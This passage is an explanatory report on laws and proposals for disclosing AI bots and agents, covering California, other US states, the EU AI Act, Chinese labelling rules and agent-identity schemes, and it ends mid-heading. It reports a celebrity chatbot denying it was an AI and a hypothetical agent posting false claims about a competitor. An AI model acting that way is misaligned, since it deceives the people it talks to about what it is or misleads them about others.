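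The bill also redefined a bot as an account or application that a reasonable person could take for human and whose posts are substantially all outputs of generative AI. The law would no longer have covered a simple script that posts prewritten messages, even if people mistook it for a human.

The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of AB 410 gives an example of why the bill covered a bot's answers as well as its label. Meta had released chatbots modelled on celebrities, with a notice in the chat that AI generated the messages. When WIRED asked one of them, a chef called Max, whether it was an AI, it denied being one and replied "I'm the real deal, baby!" The notice would probably have been a complete defence under SB 1001, but the denial would have violated AB 410.

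The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of *AB 410* (2025) cites a study in which most of the 1,000 participants could not tell real people's social media posts from a bot's. The analysis also explains that the bill would have repealed the platform exemption so that platforms using their own bots to talk to people would have to disclose them like anyone else.

Public prosecutors could have sought $1,000 per violation. The duty to disclose arose with each new person, so an unlabelled agent that replied to 500 strangers could in theory have cost its user $500,000.

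The bill had little opposition. Microsoft supported it, the campaign group Oakland Privacy dropped its objections at the first hearing, and the Assembly passed it by 77 votes to 2. The Senate Judiciary Committee then approved it by 13 to 0. On 18 August 2025 the Senate Appropriations Committee put it on the suspense file, a list of bills that may cost the state money, and on 29 August the committee did not advance it. The only concern in the committee's analysis was the possible cost to the courts of extra lawsuits. The bill went no further before the two-year session ended in 2026.

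### What California passed instead

#### Customer service chatbots

The following year, the law that came closest to AB 410 was AB 1609 (GovBuddy, 2026), which the governor signed on 28 September 2026. It forbids large businesses to represent a customer service chatbot as human, and requires a clear disclosure if a reasonable person would be likely to mistake it for a human. Both rules apply regardless of intent. The business must also make a good-faith effort to connect customers with a human within 15 minutes or offer an appointment within one business day. Penalties run up to $5,000 for an initial violation and $10,000 for each later one, and only public prosecutors can sue.

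The bookshop's agent meets the definition of a customer service chatbot when it answers questions about orders, but the law doesn't cover the shop because it applies only to businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Even for a national bookselling chain, the law would fit social networks poorly. It covers responses to "user inputs", and a post about new arrivals isn't a response to one. It also uses account addresses to identify the California residents it protects, and a stranger commenting under a post may not have an address on file.

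#### Hidden marks in images, video and audio

SB 1000, signed two days later, took effect immediately. It amends the California AI Transparency Act, which regulates developers of generative AI systems. According to CalMatters (2026), developers must, where technically feasible, embed a hidden mark in any image, video or audio their system creates or alters. The mark gives the developer's name, the system and version, the time, a unique identifier, and whether the system created or altered the content. Developers must also offer a free tool that reads the marks.

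SB 1000 removed a threshold of one million monthly users, so small developers now have the same duties as large ones. It also removed a duty to offer users the option of a visible label. The legislature said it was concerned that visible and hidden information might conflict and so damage trust in both.

The law does not require marks in text. If the bookshop's agent posts an AI-made picture of a shop window, the picture should carry the laboratory's mark, but the caption and replies need not. If the laboratory licenses its system to the agent service, it must tell the service about the service's duties under the law. If it learns that the service has altered the system so that it no longer complies, it has 72 hours to end the licence or send a formal notice, though it has no duty to check for such changes.

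#### Large platforms from January 2027

A hidden mark is of little use to readers unless somebody displays it. AB 853, which the governor signed in October 2025, gives this job to platforms with more than two million monthly users, including social networks, search engines, and messaging services that let people send content to more than 100 users at once (AGORA's *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)* (2025) has the full text). The legislature rewrote the duties in September 2026 before they had begun. Under the new version, in GovBuddy's *AB 2713* (2026), a large platform must from 1 January 2027:

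- detect whether content carries data about its origin,
- show users whether those data identify it as AI-made, and name the system,
- let users inspect the data, and
- not knowingly strip the data out, as far as this is technically feasible.

A platform has to read marks in widely adopted formats, but it doesn't have to work out whether an unmarked picture is AI-made. That is less than Instagram and Facebook set out to do with their own labels. The penalty under the act is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation.

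Together, these laws require the laboratory to mark a picture and the network to show the mark to readers. The bookshop owner and the agent service only have to leave the mark alone. The mark identifies the origin of a file but not who runs the account that posts it, so it does not expose an agent that posts real photographs with machine-written captions.

#### Agents that write to the government

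SB 1159 deals with agents that take part in public life. In 2025, the air pollution authority for the Los Angeles region received more than 20,000 comments, apparently generated by an AI-powered advocacy platform, on a proposal to phase out gas appliances. When staff contacted a small sample of the people named as commenters, at least three said they had not written anything, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026) analysis. The authority's board rejected the proposal.

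The governor signed SB 1159 on 30 September 2026. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026), AI systems and autonomous agents are not "persons" or "members of the public" under seven sets of laws, including those on public records, open meetings and environmental review. An agent therefore can't demand records or comment on a regulation in its own right. People may still use agents to take part, as long as the volume is "reasonably consistent with ordinary participation by a natural person". The law also bans knowingly using AI to pretend that a real person contacted an agency.

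Oakland Privacy and the First Amendment Coalition opposed the bill, arguing that it would create barriers to participation and do little about fraud. The committee's amendments partly addressed this objection by protecting people's own use of AI and adding the ban on false identities. That ban is more useful than the new definition of "person", which would not have exposed the gas appliance comments because they were submitted under human names.

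The law lets agencies check for AI-generated content with the detection tools that developers must provide under the AI Transparency Act. Those tools are only required to cover images, video and audio, so they would not have helped with 20,000 emails.

### New Jersey, Maine and Utah

Other states have stricter rules than SB 1001, with no intent test. The New Jersey Legislature's *Chapter 486* (2019) requires anyone who uses a bot to sell or advertise goods or real estate, or to seek support in an election, to disclose it at the outset. It defines a bot as an account whose posts are not "directly generated by a live natural person". Because of the word "directly", an owner cannot argue that her instructions make her the source of the posts. Penalties start at $2,500 and reach $10,000 for a third offence. Like California, New Jersey exempts service providers of platforms.

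The Maine Legislature's *Maine Revised Statutes* (2025) bar a business from using a chatbot or other computer technology in a way that could lead a reasonable consumer to believe they are dealing with a human, unless the business clearly notifies the consumer. According to DLA Piper, plaintiffs don't have to show that anybody was misled or harmed. Most customers of a small bookshop would assume that a friendly reply from its account came from the owner, so an owner who uses a chatbot to reply probably needs to label the replies. Maine's law does not cover elections.

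Utah's rule is the lightest. A supplier must disclose that a customer is dealing with generative AI if the customer makes "a clear and unambiguous request" to know (Utah Legislature, 2026). A safe harbor protects suppliers whose AI clearly discloses from the outset that it is AI (Counsel Stack, *Safe harbor*, 2026).

If the bookshop has customers in all four states, week one works out as follows:

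| State | What the law covers | When disclosure is due | The bookshop in week one |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Sales and votes | Only as a defence for someone who intends to deceive | No label needed |
| New Jersey | Sales, advertising and elections | At the outset | Label needed |
| Maine | Trade with consumers | If a reasonable consumer could be misled | Label probably needed |
| Utah | Consumer transactions | If the customer clearly asks | True answer needed |

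A single label that met New Jersey's standard would satisfy all four laws, so the differences between states are less of a burden than they look. But a label alone doesn't solve a problem with Utah's rule, under which the owner's compliance can depend on what her agent answers. If it denies being an AI, she is in breach, and she can reduce that risk only by testing the agent or labelling it from the start.

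Newer laws on companion chatbots, which people use for conversation and emotional support, contain a possible compromise. According to the law firm ZwillGen, Connecticut and Washington require operators to take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from claiming to be human, even when someone asks directly. Under such a rule, an operator who had tested the agent properly would not be liable for a single false claim to be human.

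New York's law on "synthetic performers" addresses a different kind of impersonation by requiring advertisers to disclose AI-made people in visual advertisements. The bookshop would need a notice if its agent posted a video advertisement showing an invented bookseller.

### Federal law

Congress has not passed a general law requiring bots to identify themselves. The closest equivalent is the FTC Act's ban on deceptive practices. DLA Piper reads this ban as requiring a business to disclose a chatbot when customers would not expect one and knowing about it would be likely to affect their choices. For example, a customer may well care whether whoever recommends a book has read it, but not who tells them the opening hours. The FTC would have to argue this case by case, and the ban doesn't apply to political bots because it covers only commerce.

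The federal government has also tried to discourage state laws. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy. In February 2026, the White House wrote to Utah legislators that one AI bill was "unfixable", according to JD Supra's *AI Chatbot Regulation* (2026). But an executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so state bot laws stay in force unless Congress overrides them or a court strikes them down. California passed its 2026 laws after the order.

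### The free-speech objection

The most likely ground for a court to strike down a bot law is the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. The objection has four premises:

1. What a bot posts is somebody's speech.
2. A compulsory label forces that person to say something.
3. Enforcing the label threatens their right to speak anonymously.
4. The duty burdens harmless bots along with deceptive ones.

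Few people dispute that a bot's posts are speech. A person who programs a bot to post poems is publishing poems. This is less obvious with an AI agent, whose owner may disagree with what it wrote, but the owner still chose to publish through it, and readers have their own interest in receiving its posts.

The objection that bot disclosure laws compel speech has strong precedents. In *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that made professional fundraisers tell potential donors how much of their past collections had reached charities, even though the information was true and useful. Advertisers have less protection. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a state can require factual, uncontroversial information in advertising if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and is not unduly burdensome. A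 statement that an AI runs the account seems to qualify. In *Citizens United* (2010), the Court also accepted rules requiring sponsors of election messages to identify themselves.

SB 1001 stays within these two areas, which makes it easier to defend. AB 410 would have applied to fiction, jokes and arguments about religion, where neither precedent helps much.

The **anonymity** argument relies on *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), in which the Court protected a woman who had handed out unsigned leaflets against a school tax. A bot label doesn't name anyone, but Lamo and Calo (2019) argue in *Regulating Bot Speech* that enforcement could still threaten anonymity. If the state accuses an account of being an unlabelled bot, a human writer may have to come forward to disprove it. This is a serious problem for political accounts, especially now that machine text is hard to tell from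 human text, but much less so for a shop that already trades under its own name. A law could reduce the danger by requiring prosecutors to have good evidence of automation before they seek anybody's identity.

The burden on harmless bots depends on how the law defines them. AB 410 would have left out bots that no reasonable person could mistake for a human, so an account that posts the weather every morning would probably have been exempt. A novelist who runs a bot account for a fictional character would have had to disclose that it was a bot. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court struck down notices that California required from pregnancy centres, partly because a 29-word statement in as many as 13 languages could drown out a centre's own message. A one-word bot label wouldn't drown out a message, but the Court also expected the state to show that the harm it wanted to prevent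 was real.

Courts have blocked two of the three laws that California passed in 2024 on election deepfakes, according to the Assembly committee's analysis of SB 1159. One required platforms to remove and disclose certain content, and the other prohibited distributing certain deceptive material. The third, which only requires campaigns to disclose AI-altered material, was not blocked. That fits the view that labeling rules are legally safer than bans, though it may only mean that nobody had challenged the third law.

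None of these arguments makes a narrow commercial rule like New Jersey's look unconstitutional. A rule covering all bots on all subjects is much more vulnerable to a constitutional challenge, and a state defending it would need evidence that labels do some good.

### Do labels change what people believe or share?

In experiments, the effect of disclosing a bot differs for buying, sharing and being persuaded, and is largest for buying. In *Machines vs. Humans*, Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial company to sales calls from either human workers or a chatbot. The chatbot sold as much as proficient workers when it did not disclose that it was a bot. When it disclosed this before the conversation, purchases fell by more than 79.7 percent. Customers who knew they were talking to a bot were curt with it and thought it less knowledgeable, although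 it followed the same script.

The experiment predates modern language models, and people may have grown used to talking to AI since then. But if even part of the effect remains, a shop that labels its agent loses sales to a competitor that doesn't. Few businesses would therefore label their agents voluntarily, which is a good argument for a legal duty. The effect also suggests that customers regard the information as important, which the FTC would have to establish.

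Labels have a smaller effect on news sharing. In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (2024), Altay and Gilardi ran two experiments with 4,976 participants in the United States and Britain. Labeling a headline as AI-generated made people rate it as less accurate and made them less willing to share it. The effect was a third as large as that of labeling the headline false, but it was much the same whether the headline was true or false, and it also applied to headlines that humans had written. People assumed that "AI-generated" meant no human had checked the text. This assumption is usually correct for agent accounts, so some extra caution is reasonable, but it is wrong when a journalist has used AI to shorten a headline, and the label then does unfair damage.

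Labels seem least effective at reducing persuasion. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some that an expert AI model had written it, others that a human policy expert had, and the rest nothing. The messages moved opinions by 9.74 percentage points on average. Nearly 95 percent of those who saw a label believed it, but the labels did not significantly affect how far people changed their minds, how accurate they thought the message was, or whether they meant to share it.

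The results on sharing may differ from Altay and Gilardi's because the studies used different material. Readers have little besides the source by which to judge a headline, but they can weigh the reasons in a policy message regardless of who wrote it. Calling the AI an "expert" may also have reduced the distrust that a plain AI label causes.

All three experiments label one message or conversation at a time, so they didn't test whether a reader who sees twenty posts marked "AI" would discount the apparent crowd, even if each argument is as persuasive as before. They also can't measure what happens when only honest operators label their agents. Readers may then start to treat every unlabelled account as human.

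## Disclosure rules in the European Union and China

American bot laws put the duty to disclose on whoever uses the bot. In the European Union, the AI Act divides that duty between the company that makes an agent, which must build the disclosure in, and whoever runs the agent, who must label some of what it publishes. China's labelling rules are almost a year older and also give social networks some responsibility.

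### Article 50 of the AI Act

Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. It contains two duties for providers, meaning the makers of finished systems, and two for deployers:

| Paragraph | Who must act | Duty | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50(1) | Provider | Design systems that interact with people so that those people learn they are dealing with an AI | The AI's nature is obvious |
| 50(2) | Provider | Put machine-readable marks in generated text, images, audio and video, and make them detectable | Standard editing, such as spelling correction |
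| 50(3) | Deployer | Tell people when a system reads their emotions or sorts them by biometric data | Criminal investigations that the law permits |
| 50(4) | Deployer | Disclose deep fakes, and AI text that informs the public on matters of public interest | For text, human review plus editorial responsibility; a lighter duty for artistic deep fakes |

Paragraph 3 hardly matters for agent accounts. The European Commission's *Annex to the Communication to the Commission* (2026) contains guidelines on all four duties, issued on 20 July. The guidelines require the notice to reach each person no later than their first interaction with the system or first exposure to its output, and a line in the terms of use is not enough.

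Generative systems that were already on the market in August had until 2 December to start marking their output, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026). The extension applied only to marking, so from August older agents still had to tell people that they were AI.

The fine for a breach can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies the limit is the lower of the two, so an agent service with a turnover of €2 million risks at most €60,000. Anybody with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to the national authority. The Commission's AI Office supervises providers that make both the system and its underlying model. It would therefore presumably handle Grok, while a national authority would handle the bookshop's agent service,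 which uses another company's model.

### What the guidelines ask of agents

Article 50 does not mention agents, but the European Commission applies paragraph 1 to any agent that can exchange messages or actions with people and respond to them, even if the agent starts the exchange. The Commission's examples include "AI bots on social networks and media". When the provider can't know in advance whom an agent will meet, as is often the case, it must design the agent to identify itself wherever it is reasonably likely to be dealing with a person.

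The EU rule covers far more than California's SB 1001. It applies whether or not anyone intends to deceive, and whether the agent is selling books or discussing religion. Its exception for obvious cases is narrow, because an average member of the audience must have almost no doubt that they are dealing with an AI. The Commission does not allow the exception where the audience includes children or other people who may not recognise an AI, so it is nearly useless on a public social network.

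Providers can choose the form of the notice, such as a label at the top of an email or a badge beside a chat, but an invisible watermark or the word "assistant" is not enough. One clear notice is usually sufficient, but the agent must also disclose that it is an AI whenever somebody asks. Meta's chef chatbot, which denied being an AI, would have broken this rule. California's AB 410 would have imposed similar requirements on the person using the bot rather than the provider.

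The Commission also wants agents to disclose the person they act for. This is the most ambitious part of the guidelines and has the weakest legal basis. Article 50(1) only requires that people learn they are dealing with an AI system, and the Commission mentions only that in its general description of the notice.

#### What "non-binding" means

The guidelines create no duties of their own, so a regulator can fine a company for breaching Article 50 but not for ignoring the guidelines. The Court of Justice of the European Union has final authority to interpret the article. If a provider's agent says "I am an AI" but does not say whose AI it is, the provider can argue that it has done everything the law requires.

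The guidelines still matter because, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update*, they are intended to shape enforcement by national authorities. A provider that follows them can expect little trouble, while one that doesn't may still win in court but has to pay for the lawsuit.

#### Whom the agent should name

The second disclosure can be awkward, as with the emails from iLands' agents. Razzlo's offer named the service but not a user. That comes close to what the Commission wants only if the agent was working for iLands, which is as unclear here as it was under American spam law.

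Naming the person also reduces privacy. The European Commission tells providers not to put information about the creator of content in the machine-readable marks, because the marks should record how something was made, not who made it. An agent's reply on a social network would then contain an anonymous mark but appear next to a person's name. The guidelines do not settle whether a pseudonym would be enough. Someone who runs an agent to discuss an illness or a political opinion would have good reason to want one.

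#### The code of practice

The European Commission announced a voluntary code on 10 June in *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026). The code covers marking, deep fakes and public-interest text. The Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated content* describes an optional EU icon, in three versions, that deployers can use as a label.

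Regulators will focus on whether companies that sign the code keep to it. Companies that do not sign must show by other means that they comply with the law, and can expect more requests for information. The code does not cover the duty in paragraph 1, which matters most for agent accounts, so agent providers have only the guidelines to follow on that duty.

### Why the social network is not a deployer

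The European Commission interprets a deployer's authority over an AI system as taking responsibility for the decision to use it and for how it is used. Hosts that only pass on other people's AI content do not have this authority. The network that stores the bookshop's posts therefore has no duties under Article 50, and neither does a broadcaster that shows someone else's deep fake. The Commission "strongly" encourages both to preserve marks and labels, but it cannot fine them for removing those marks and labels.

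The Digital Services Act partly fills this gap for the largest networks. It lists prominently marking realistic fakes, whether made with AI or ordinary editing software, as one of several possible measures for reducing systemic risks. Machine-readable marks make this easier because networks can read them automatically.

Labels also don't affect whether a post is illegal. If the rival shop reports the false allegation in week two, the network has to assess it the same way with or without an AI label. In Britain, by contrast, a label may make a post harder to class as illegal.

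A network that offers its own AI tools can become a provider, as X probably has with Grok. If it gives users a labelling tool, as Instagram does, deployers may use that tool to meet their duty, but they remain responsible if the label is missing.

### Where the duties run out

#### A private person's deep fakes

The AI Act exempts people who use AI for "purely personal, non-professional activity" from deployers' duties. The European Commission gives the example of individuals who make deep fakes in their personal capacity and spread them on social media. A man whose agent posts fake videos of his mayor every day would therefore not have to label them, however many people watch. The company that provides the video tool must still mark the videos, but viewers can't see these marks, and the social network doesn't have to show the marks unless another law requires it.

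The exemption does not apply when the activity regularly brings in money or forms part of someone's work. Running an account that earns advertising income every month is therefore professional. Volunteering to post under a political party's authority is too, because the party is then the deployer. A volunteer who campaigns alone is harder to classify, because the campaigning is unpaid but not obviously "purely" personal.

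The Court of Justice may not accept the Commission's example. In *Lindqvist* (2003), it held that a similar exemption in data protection law, for purely personal or household activity, did not cover publishing information on the internet for an indefinite number of people. If the court read the AI Act in the same way, an agent that posts publicly would rarely count as personal use. But the court does not have to follow data protection law when it interprets the AI Act, and the Commission's reading spares millions of people a legal duty when they share a joke image.

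#### A hobbyist's open-source agent

The AI Act exempts most software released under a free and open-source licence, but not AI systems covered by Article 50. According to the European Commission, people who give away components such as software, models or tools have no obligations under Article 50 if these are not AI systems in themselves.

OpenClaw does nothing until its owner connects a language model to it. If OpenClaw is only a component, its creator has no disclosure duty under Article 50. The company that supplies the model has none either, because the article applies to systems and not to models. That leaves the hobbyist who combines the two. The Commission treats a company that builds a chatbot for its own use as the chatbot's provider, and the same reasoning seems to make the hobbyist a provider too. The personal-use exemption would not help the hobbyist, since it removes only the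 duties of deployers.

The hobbyist would then have to build in a disclosure, mark the agent's text and give the public a way to detect the marks. Very few people who install OpenClaw could do the last two, and regulators are unlikely to insist that they do.

It would be more sensible to treat OpenClaw as a finished system, because it is ready to run once the owner adds a key for the model. Its developers would then have to ship it with a disclosure, which might take one line in a default file. However, the act defines an AI system as one that can infer how to produce its output, and OpenClaw cannot do that without a model. Neither reading is clearly right, and the choice between them determines who is responsible for many of the agents on Moltbook.

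The owner could also delete the line. Paragraph 1 binds only the provider, and only for the system as the provider released it. A business that removes the disclosure may be misleading its customers under consumer law, but a private person who removes it does not seem to breach Article 50.

#### Agents that only like and repost

The duty to mark content covers only what an agent generates or alters. The European Commission excludes output that only reproduces existing content, as well as actions such as a web request or a click in a browser. Likes and ordinary reposts therefore need no mark, but a post that the agent paraphrases before publishing does, because the text is new. The rule would mostly not have applied to the agents on Moltbook that copied other messages word for word.

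The deployer's duties don't apply either, because they cover only deep fakes and text that the deployer's own system has generated or manipulated. Someone whose agent reposts a stranger's deep fake 500 times does not have to label it under Article 50.

The remaining duty, to disclose an interaction, probably does not cover an agent that can only click. The Commission's definition of an interaction includes actions that elicit a human response, and a like can do that, for instance when someone follows back. But the definition also requires a conversational or responsive exchange, which such an agent does not have. A company could therefore run one agent that writes posts and identifies itself as an AI, and fifty that only like those posts and never have to disclose anything.

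Posts that only other agents read are also exempt, but people can read Moltbook, so its posts need marks like any other text.

#### Editorial responsibility without review

AI text on a matter of public interest needs no label if a person has reviewed it and somebody holds editorial responsibility for it. Both conditions must hold, so the European Commission would not exempt an agent account that posts local news without review, even if its owner wrote "Editor: J. Smith" in the profile. The reviewer must examine the substance and at least check the facts. A check by another AI or a quick look at the grammar does not count, and the exemption is lost if an AI substantially changes the text after the review.

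An agent account can't meet these conditions, since by definition nobody approves each post. An owner who wants the exemption has to start approving every one. An account that posts every 20 minutes publishes 72 posts a day, and at ten minutes each, checking them would take 12 hours.

Human review is hard to prove because readers can't see whether anybody checked the facts, and a regulator would have to ask for records. A claim to have reviewed 72 posts a day would be easy to doubt, but an owner who only pretends to check two posts a day may never get caught.

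The duty to label public-interest text also applies only to published text, so it does not cover political messages that an agent sends to thousands of people one at a time. If the agent can answer replies, it must still identify itself as an AI under paragraph 1.

### Week one at the bookshop

If the bookshop is in the European Union, the agent service is the provider, because it offers the agent under its own name. The owner is a deployer even though she doesn't run the software, because the European Commission requires only that she decide what the system is for and how to use it, not that she have technical control. A client that lets its advertising agency decide whether to use AI is not a deployer, but the bookshop owner chose an AI agent and wrote its instructions.

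The owner does not have to label the posts in week one because they are advertising, which the Commission does not regard as informing the public on matters of public interest. But a later post that recommends a book by claiming it proves a vaccine is dangerous would need a label, even though its purpose is to sell the book, because it makes a claim about public health.

The problem is the agent's answers to customers, for which the service is responsible. The service should have built the agent to tell each customer that it is an AI. As under SB 1001, a notice in the profile may not be enough. The account has the shop's name on it, so it already discloses on whose behalf the agent acts. But readers cannot tell from the name that the same service runs 19 other accounts, which they would need to know in week three.

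The service must also mark the text so that software can recognise it as AI-generated. Text is the hardest kind of content to mark, and the act only requires what is technically feasible. Besides watermarks, the Commission mentions logs and fingerprints, which the service could use to check a suspicious sentence against a record of what its agents have written. The service may rely on the laboratory's marking technology but remains responsible if that technology does not work.

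The owner has duties of her own when the agent posts pictures. The Commission's definition of a deep fake covers realistic depictions of things that could plausibly exist, whether or not anyone intends to deceive. A lifelike AI-made picture of a bookseller who doesn't exist would normally need a visible label, and so would one that makes the shop look grander than it is. A photograph of a real book against an AI-made background would not need one, as long as it gives a fair impression of the book. Since the agent publishes pictures without asking her, she has to make sure in advance that it labels the ones that need it.

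A label may reduce the owner's sales, so she has little reason to complain about a missing notice. Enforcement will therefore probably depend on customers and competitors.

### China's labelling measures

Text from services that imitate a person generally needs a visible label in China, even if it only advertises books. China's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* took effect on 1 September 2025 and cover text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes. According to Caixin's *China Enforces AI Content Labeling Rules to Curb Misuse* (2025), four agencies issued the measures, including the Cyberspace Administration of China (the country's internet regulator) and the Ministry of Public Security.

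China's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), in AGORA's unofficial English translation, distinguishes between explicit labels, which people can see or hear, and implicit labels in a file's metadata. The implicit label contains a reference number and the name or code of the service that made the content, so it helps trace a file to a company, though not directly to a user. The explicit label is compulsory where the output might confuse the public. An older regulation, available in the legal database CYRILLA, lists these cases, which include "smart dialogue" and "smart writing" that simulate a natural person.

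The biggest difference from Europe is that platforms have to act too. Before a network in China shows a post, it must look for signs of AI and choose a label according to what it finds:

- If the metadata identify the content as AI-generated, the label must tell users so.
- If the metadata contain nothing but the user declares the content to be AI-generated, the label must warn that it may be.
- If there is neither, but the platform detects a visible AI label or other traces of AI, it must label the content as suspected.

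In each case the network also adds its own name or code and a reference number to the metadata. It must provide a labelling tool and remind users to declare AI content. Users must declare this content whenever they publish it, and the measures contain no exemption for personal use. The man with the fake videos of his mayor would have to declare them in China, and if he didn't, the network might still label them.

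An AI service may provide output without a visible label if the user asks for it and the service's terms make clear that the user is then responsible for labelling. The service must keep the logs for at least six months. Nobody may maliciously remove, alter or hide a label, or supply tools for doing so.

The system is less strict in practice. In an interview summarised in Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China’s AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules*, the official in charge said that platforms do not have to detect AI content and that the metadata record only the latest platform, to hold down costs. The official also said that large platforms had complied quickly and that disinformation had less room to spread, but a regulator is not a neutral judge of its own rules. OCPL's *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* describes compliance as a matter of degree, with recurring campaigns to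 keep violations within a tolerable range. The measures set no fines and leave penalties to other laws.

If the bookshop were in China, the service would have to label the agent's posts and replies, the owner would have to declare them, and the network would have to add a label if it found the declaration or the metadata. This gives three parties a chance to catch a missing label. But a network may also mark a person's own writing as suspected AI, and this will happen more often the more strictly it checks. The likes in week three would not be covered here either, because the measures apply to content and not votes.

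### Chinese rules on agents in 2026

China has also begun to regulate agents specifically. On 8 May 2026 three government bodies issued a policy document on them, which Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* translates in full. The document distinguishes decisions that only the user may take, those an agent may take with the user's authorisation, and those it may take by itself. Under the document, users should keep the final say, and agents must not exceed their authorisation.

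The document does not specify which of the three groups covers publishing a post, which is the most important question for an agent account. Much of it instructs authorities to "explore" or "study" something, so it is better evidence of where Chinese law is heading than of what the law already requires. It calls for measures to stop agents from generating and spreading false information, and for ways to trace what agents do in key settings. Everyday uses would mostly need self-assessment, reporting and supervision by platforms, while sensitive sectors could face registration, testing and recalls.

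China is also developing standards for AI agents. In June, it adopted its first national standard for connecting agents, which gives them "digital ID cards" (Cao, 2026, *AI agents get 'digital ID cards' under China's first connectivity standard*). In July, a standards committee consulted on security requirements, including identity checks, for agents that deal with one another (MLex, 2026, *China seeks views on AI agent interaction security standard*).

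China's binding rules on human-like AI services have had the quickest effect. Five agencies issued them in April, and they took effect on 15 July (Latham & Watkins, *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*, 2026). Shortly before that date, ByteDance and Alibaba moved to disable the human-like custom agents in their AI apps, Doubao and Qwen (Chen, *Are we human?*, 2026).

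## Proposals to tie each agent to a responsible person

China's "digital ID cards" belong to a wider effort to attach something more useful than an AI label to each agent. Even if the bookshop's account carried a perfect label, the rival in week two would still not know whom to contact. Researchers and engineers have proposed numbers, signatures, registered owners and lists of permissions, and they tend to call all of it "agent identity". The term runs together four questions:

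| Question | Answer for the bookshop's account | Who needs the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is this an AI? | Yes | Readers deciding how much weight to give a post |
| Which agent is it? | One particular agent among the 20 that the service runs | The network, if it wants to stop that agent and not the others |
| Who answers for it? | The owner, the service or both | The rival with a complaint |
| What was it allowed to do? | Post about the shop and reply to customers | Whoever has to decide if the agent exceeded its instructions |

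Answering one question may leave the others open. An account can be correctly labeled as AI without identifying its owner, and a network can have an owner's name on file but no record that an agent does the posting.

### Numbers for agents

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposed an ID for each instance, or running copy, of an AI system. The ID consists of a unique string and attributes such as a description of the model, a record of past incidents, and links to any instance that created this one or was created by it. Whoever deals with the agent receives the ID along with the agent's output.

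The links would help investigators trace groups of accounts. If one agent starts 20 others, each of their IDs points back to the original, so an investigator who catches one can find the rest. The paper's example is a ring of agents that make scam calls. Chan and colleagues concede that the police could probably trace such a ring through internet providers anyway, and that IDs might only save time.

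Chan and colleagues' working definition of an instance is roughly a chat session, which fits posting agents badly. Wilson and colleagues' agents each had about 400 sessions in a week. If each session had a new ID, nobody could use the IDs to count complaints about an agent. Chan and colleagues tentatively suggest that a saved session should keep its ID when the user reloads it. A posting agent would need a similar rule, so that it keeps its ID when a new session loads its memory.

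A later paper, *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025), separates the ID from two things it might contain. Identity binding links an agent to a person or company that the law recognises. Certification means somebody vouches for a claim about the agent, for example that a person regularly reviews its actions.

An agent can be tied to its owner without making the owner's name public. A trusted intermediary could hold the name and release it only under set conditions, as internet providers do in criminal investigations. Licence plates work in much the same way, since passers-by see a number and the registry holds the owner's name.

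Certification has worked poorly online before. Chan and colleagues cite TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. One study found that the certified sites were less trustworthy than the uncertified ones. If a social network gave certified agents more reach, certification could likewise attract untrustworthy operators unless somebody checked the certifiers.

Scientific publishing has a working prototype. *AICID* (2026) gives each AI system that contributes to research a permanent number and a public page, which should list its model, version and human operator. Journals could require the number with each manuscript because they already examine every submission, whereas a social network accepts posts from anyone with an account.

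### A grant that the owner signs

An agent that works inside somebody's account needs that person's permission, and current systems record the permission poorly. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of standards, traces the problem to OAuth 2.0, the standard that lets people give one application access to their account on another. OAuth is designed for cases where a person is present to approve the access and one application uses it on one service, but agents can act hours after the approval and pass work along a chain of services.

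Without changes to the standard, a developer can either let the agent reuse its owner's access token, so the service cannot tell the agent from its owner, or give the agent a permanent key with far more power than it needs. Moltbook's keys had a similar weakness.

South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, proposed to extend OAuth and its companion for signing in, OpenID Connect. Their scheme uses three tokens, which are signed records that other services can check:

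1. The owner signs in with an identity provider, such as Google, which issues a token about her.
2. She registers the agent with the same provider, and the agent gets a token that describes it. The agent's vendor could do this automatically.
3. She signs a delegation token that refers to the other two. It lists what the agent may do, when the permission expires and where a service can check whether she has withdrawn it.
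4. The agent presents the tokens, and the service verifies them before it lets the agent act.

*OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a similar proposal, includes a sample token for an email assistant. The token identifies the model, the company that provides it and the user who delegated the work. It is valid for 24 hours and allows the assistant to read email, draft email and view a calendar. It does not include permission to send email, so a mail service that enforced the token would refuse to send the drafts.

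Such a record would have helped with the iLands emails, where it is unclear whether users had agreed to let their agents write to strangers. It would have helped much less with the bookshop, because the agent in week two would have acted within its permissions. A grant can allow posting and forbid direct messages because software can tell the two apart, but it cannot forbid spreading false claims about competitors in the same way, since somebody has to judge whether a claim is false.

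South and colleagues acknowledge that plain-language instructions are too vague to enforce on their own, so they suggest that a language model translate the owner's wishes into strict permissions for the owner to check. They also warn that the identity provider could track an agent across every service it uses. Using a different pseudonym for each service would reduce the tracking but make the system more complicated.

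In April 2026, according to *AI Identity*, no widely deployed token carried a delegation chain that a service could verify cryptographically.

### Signed web requests

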